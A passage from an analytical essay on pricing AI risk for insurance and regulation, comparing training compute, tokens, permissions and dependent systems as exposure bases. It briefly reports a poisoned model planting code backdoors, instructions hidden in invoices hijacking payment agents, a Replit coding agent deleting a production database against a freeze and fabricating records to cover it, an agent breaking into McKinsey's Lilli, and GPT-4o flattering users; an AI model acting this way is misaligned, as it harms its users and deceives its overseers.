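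The last difference on the list is probably the most serious. In a banking crisis, a central bank can lend to banks that run short of money, but nobody can do anything equivalent after a misaligned model has spread. The buffers are also less useful after a failure. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, even if no regulator foresaw it. Most measures in a safety buffer, such as testing, make failure less likely or limit its spread rather than compensate for harm, and they probably work best against dangers that somebody anticipated.

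### The charge of false assurance

Mehta anticipates the objection that the proposal would copy the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work. Enforcement is one of those conditions, but neither of the suggested US coordinators, the Bureau of Industry and Security (which handles export controls) and CAISI, has the power to demand reports of AI incidents. The government has also directed CAISI towards standards and innovation. The proposal therefore begins as a voluntary pilot.

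The paper replies that it borrows the function of the banking rules, not their exact form, and that the pilot exercises would test the scores. This is a reasonable defence of running the pilots, and Mehta is open about the limits of the comparison, but it would not justify relying on the scores before the pilots are complete. German regulators had approved the banks' models, but the resulting requirements left those banks with much less capital than actual default rates implied they needed.

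A pilot without consequences would also miss the problem that Behn and colleagues found, because the banks' estimates were biased only where they determined how much capital the banks needed. A better pilot would attach restrictions to the scores of some models and not others, as Germany's gradual reform did with loans. Researchers could then check whether companies reported lower autonomy and reach for the models whose scores carried restrictions.

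## Measuring exposure by use instead of training compute

It is harder for a company to skew a risk score when the score depends on something the company already records for other reasons. Insurers have long used such quantities, which they call exposure bases, as the units for counting how much they are covering.

In the United States, the usual exposure base for workplace injury insurance is payroll. Suppose an office and a roofing firm each pay $2 million a year in wages. At illustrative rates of 20 cents per $100 of payroll for the office and $15 per $100 for the roofing firm, their annual premiums would be $4,000 and $300,000. Payroll measures the amount of work, and the rate reflects how dangerous each unit of that work is.

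A good exposure base should rise with expected loss, be easy to verify and be hard to manipulate. Payroll does fairly well on all three. More hours of work mean more injuries, auditors can compare payroll with tax records, and an employer who hides wages from the insurer may have to hide them from the tax office too. Miles driven are a better guide to car accidents than the number of cars, but insurers mostly charged by the car because drivers could understate their mileage and checking it was expensive. Recording devices in vehicles have since made mileage much easier to verify.

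### Training compute as an exposure base

Training compute does badly on the first test because it is the same for a bakery and a bank that use the same model. Miles driven and payroll also build up over a policy year, whereas a model's training compute is fixed once training ends, whether customers run the model for a day or for three years.

Training compute tracks exposure a little better when a developer is insuring itself because, as Heim and Koessler argued, models trained with more compute tend to have more users.

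A developer has records of its training compute, but its customers and their insurers usually don't, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of several. Training compute's main strength is that it is hard to manipulate, because using fewer operations normally makes a model less capable, although developers can get around this through distillation or loose counting rules. But even a figure that nobody can fake is a poor exposure base if it doesn't rise with losses. Training compute is more useful before release, when there is no usage to measure.

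### What could be counted instead

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a model | Number of requests | One call may ask for a sentence or start a long job |
| Tokens processed | Amount of text read and written | Reading a report counts the same as ordering a payment |
| Agent running time | Hours that agents spend working | Faster chips do the same work in fewer hours |
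| Inference compute | Operations used to run the model | A smaller model lowers it, even if that model makes more mistakes |
| Dependent systems | Programs and firms that rely on the model | A hospital's records count the same as a lunch menu |
| Permissions | What the model may read, change, send or spend | They don't show how often the model acts |

Inference compute can capture what training compute misses. Ansari gives the hypothetical case of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts at inference time. Repeated attempts would cut training compute a hundredfold but increase inference compute.

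Token counts are probably the easiest of these to verify. Model providers commonly bill by the token, so both provider and customer have a reason to keep the count accurate. Permissions and dependent systems are harder to verify because an audit records them at only one moment. A firm could remove an agent's payment rights the day before an audit and restore them the day after, so an insurer would need a log covering the whole year.

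Usage records have gaps too. Ansari notes that users can spread their requests over many accounts, that a company can misstate which model it is running, and that a provider can't see open-weight models on a customer's own machines. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does. Unlike a regulator, an insurer can respond to the gaps by refusing to cover losses from any use outside the metered accounts.

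### What insurers can observe now

The most detailed plan for insuring AI agents is by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The contributors include insurers, academics and employees of AI developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for agents and so has an interest in the market growing. Their pricing starts from this formula:

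expected loss = severity × probability × usage

Severity is the average cost of an incident in dollars, and probability is the chance of an incident per unit of usage. In the earlier house example, exposure was in dollars and severity was a fraction, but the product is in dollars either way. The full premium also accounts for the system's design, the sector it works in and the risk of many customers claiming at once, and it includes a profit margin.

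Insurers can estimate severity from claims for similar human mistakes, since a leaked customer file costs much the same whether a person or an AI leaked it. Experts can attack the system to show how bad the worst cases might be. Insurers don't yet have good tables for probability, so Trout and colleagues would estimate it with tests that simulate the system's normal work. Insurers typically use a company's revenue or size as a substitute for usage, a measure Trout and colleagues call crude.

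Underwriters can also ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, whether it deals with customers, and who can stop it. They can read audits and require tests. But the answers to a questionnaire reflect only one day in the year, and policyholders often get them wrong.

Trout and colleagues want model providers to share usage data directly with insurers, as cloud companies already do for some cyber policies. The data could include the number of calls, the model version, how often the provider's filters block a request, and how often an agent makes payments or writes to outside systems. Most of these partnerships don't exist yet. A more basic problem is that insurers can't measure risks they don't know they have taken on. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it.

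### One model, two deployments

Two hypothetical customers use the same model, which has 100 billion active parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. One occasionally uses it to summarise internal documents. The other runs 500 agents that read suppliers' invoices and pay them.

| Per year | Summariser | Payment agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute behind the model | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 |
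| Tasks | 10,000 summaries | 2 million payments | 200 |
| Running time | 167 hours | 500,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Calls | 10,000 | 40 million | 4,000 |
| Tokens | 2 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^12 | 10,000 |
| Inference compute | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 10,000 |

Suppose one summary in 10,000 contains a costly error, at an average of $5,000, and one payment in 20,000 goes wrong, at an average of $2,000. The expected losses are:

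summariser: $5,000 × 1/10,000 × 10,000 = $5,000

payment agents: $2,000 × 1/20,000 × 2,000,000 = $200,000

Every measure of usage correctly ranks the payment agents above the summariser, while training compute doesn't distinguish the two customers. But the payment agents' expected loss is only 40 times the summariser's, and none of the usage ratios is close to that. The summariser's expected loss is $25 per million tokens. At that rate, the payment agents would cost $50 million a year to cover, 250 times their expected loss. The right rate for them is 10 cents per million tokens. Tokens can therefore serve as a base only if the insurer sorts deployments into classes with separate rates, as it does with clerks and roofers.

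Permissions mainly affect the size of the worst loss. If each agent can pay out $10,000 a day without approval, a fault in all 500 agents could cost $5 million in a day. With a limit of $100,000, the same fault could cost $50 million, even if the agents used no more tokens.

Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two" that underwriters can use to check permissions. An agent should have at most two of three powers: handling input from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. The payment agents have all three, because they read strangers' invoices, see the firm's accounts and send money. Someone could hide an instruction in an invoice and have an agent act on it. The summariser passes as long as it can't send or change anything. An insurer could give a discount for tighter permissions, just as cyber insurers take up to 25%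 off for excellent security. But a firm could get around the rule fairly easily by splitting the three powers between two agents that exchange messages, since each agent would pass the check alone.

### Low usage, critical access

Usage fails in the opposite direction when a model seldom runs but can do great damage. Suppose a third customer uses the same model for database maintenance. The agent runs 24 times a year and processes 12 million tokens, 6% of the summariser's total. It can also delete the company's main database and the backups. If one run in 10,000 ends that way, at a cost of $20 million, the expected loss is:

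$20,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 24 = $48,000

That is almost ten times the summariser's figure, or $4,000 per million tokens, which is 40,000 times the rate for the payment agents. An insurer that priced by tokens alone would charge this customer very little. Revenue would be no better as a basis for pricing, since the agent has nothing to do with sales.

Real incidents have shown the same pattern on a smaller scale. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. They also describe an autonomous agent that broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. After two hours of running time, which is almost nothing by any measure of usage, the agent could rewrite the instructions governing a system with more than 40,000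 users.

For a model like this, permissions and dependent systems matter more than usage, and the reach factor in Mehta's ECAR sensibly reflects this. But they can't replace usage, because the maintenance agent's expected loss would double if it ran 48 times a year with the same access. An insurer needs usage as the base and permissions to help set the rate and the limit on cover.

### When many customers rely on one model

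Insurers can cover large numbers of customers because most losses are independent. A fire in one town doesn't cause a fire in the next, so the yearly total stays close to the average. Gen Re, a company that insures other insurers, gives a hypothetical example with 10,000 cyber policies. Each policy pays out at most $2 million and costs $15,000 a year, so premiums total $150 million. About 2% of customers have an incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer expects 200 claims and $50 million in losses. If the incidents are independent, the number of claims will fall between about 173 and 227 in 19 years out of 20.

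Now suppose 4,000 of these customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has poisoned its underlying model so that the code it suggests contains a hidden backdoor. All 4,000 could claim at once, which insurers call accumulation. Together, the customers could claim up to 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion, which is 53 times the year's premiums.

As in the earlier example of three developers with the same agent software, the average doesn't show how large the losses could be in a single year. If each of the 4,000 has a 2% chance a year of suffering from the backdoor, the expected number of claims is 80 a year. But because they share one fault, they would all claim in the same year, so the insurer would get no claims in 49 years out of 50 and 4,000 in the other.

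Nobody knows whether the 2% probability is right, because no such event has happened at scale. Gen Re therefore recommends limiting the loss in the contract instead of pricing it. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for a fault in shared software, a fault in the coding assistant can cost the insurer at most $400 million, or 267% of premiums. Ordinary losses bring the total to 300%, about the level at which many reinsurance contracts stop paying. To calculate this maximum loss, the insurer doesn't need a probability, only the number of customers who depend on each supplier. Without that number, it has to assume that all 10,000 customers could claim, which raises the maximum to $1 billion.

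Trout and colleagues classify the causes of accumulation by how the losses come to coincide:

| Type | How losses coincide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Many customers depend on one supplier | A flaw in a leading developer's model, or an outage at a large cloud company |
| Correlation | One outside event affects separate deployments | An attack that works on every model, or a court ruling that widens liability |
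| Systemic | Agents cause the failure by interacting | A feedback loop like those behind stock-market flash crashes |

Dependence on a few suppliers is the easiest of these to see. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the business market for models, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. Most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps in an outage, which everyone can see, but much less when a model keeps running and gives bad answers. For example, a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and OpenAI took a week to reverse it.

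In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat independent losses as one of six conditions for a risk to be insurable. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and the only truly new obstacle to insurance they found was reliance on a few models. They worked mostly from insurers' public statements, which may differ from what the contracts cover.

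For now, insurers mostly exclude failures of the underlying model and limit cover to tens of millions of dollars. The exclusion is hard to apply because someone has to work out after a loss whether the fault lay in the developer's model or the customer's software. Finding the fault may involve running the same prompts on the model alone, and is often impossible without detailed logs.

Most of the data needed for a better measure are missing. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents rely on the same model developers, cloud companies, tools or data sources, or how much traffic passes between agents. The 80% figure doesn't fill this gap, because it measures a share of the market rather than a share of agents, or of agents with payment rights. Public databases of AI incidents rarely give costs in dollars. Some of the missing data exist but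 are held separately, since model developers know their customers and insurers know their policyholders. Matching the two lists would show an insurer how many of its policyholders depend on each developer.

### Growth in the capacity to run agents

Without a count of agents, the closest sector-wide measure is the capacity of the hardware available to run them. Epoch AI reported on 18 November 2026 that this inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with a new index of how well each chip runs models. The index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. The average unit of raw computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as much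 agent work as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6), so a count of operations would have missed much of the growth.

The estimate is a useful warning for insurers that base premiums on revenue. If a client's use of agents grew 4.6-fold while its revenue grew 10%, its premium would rise by only 10%.

Chip capacity limits how much agents can be used, but it doesn't show how much people use them. Converting capacity into a number of agents also requires strong assumptions. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run, counting each continuously running session as one agent. With today's best models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is much cheaper to run, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion. The choice of model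 changes the estimate by a factor of 11 to 57. Delays in building data centres could also leave some chips unused. And the estimate counts a chip used to summarise documents the same as one used to make payments.

How closely capacity follows use depends on demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If so, nearly all capacity would be busy, and it would be a fair guide to use. Li and Bye think supply could grow faster than demand instead.

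A sector total is also a poor guide to any one company. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued the researchers' use at the prices outside customers pay. Growth that fast can't last long, but three months of it would increase use eightfold, and an insurer that sends a questionnaire once a year could miss the increase.
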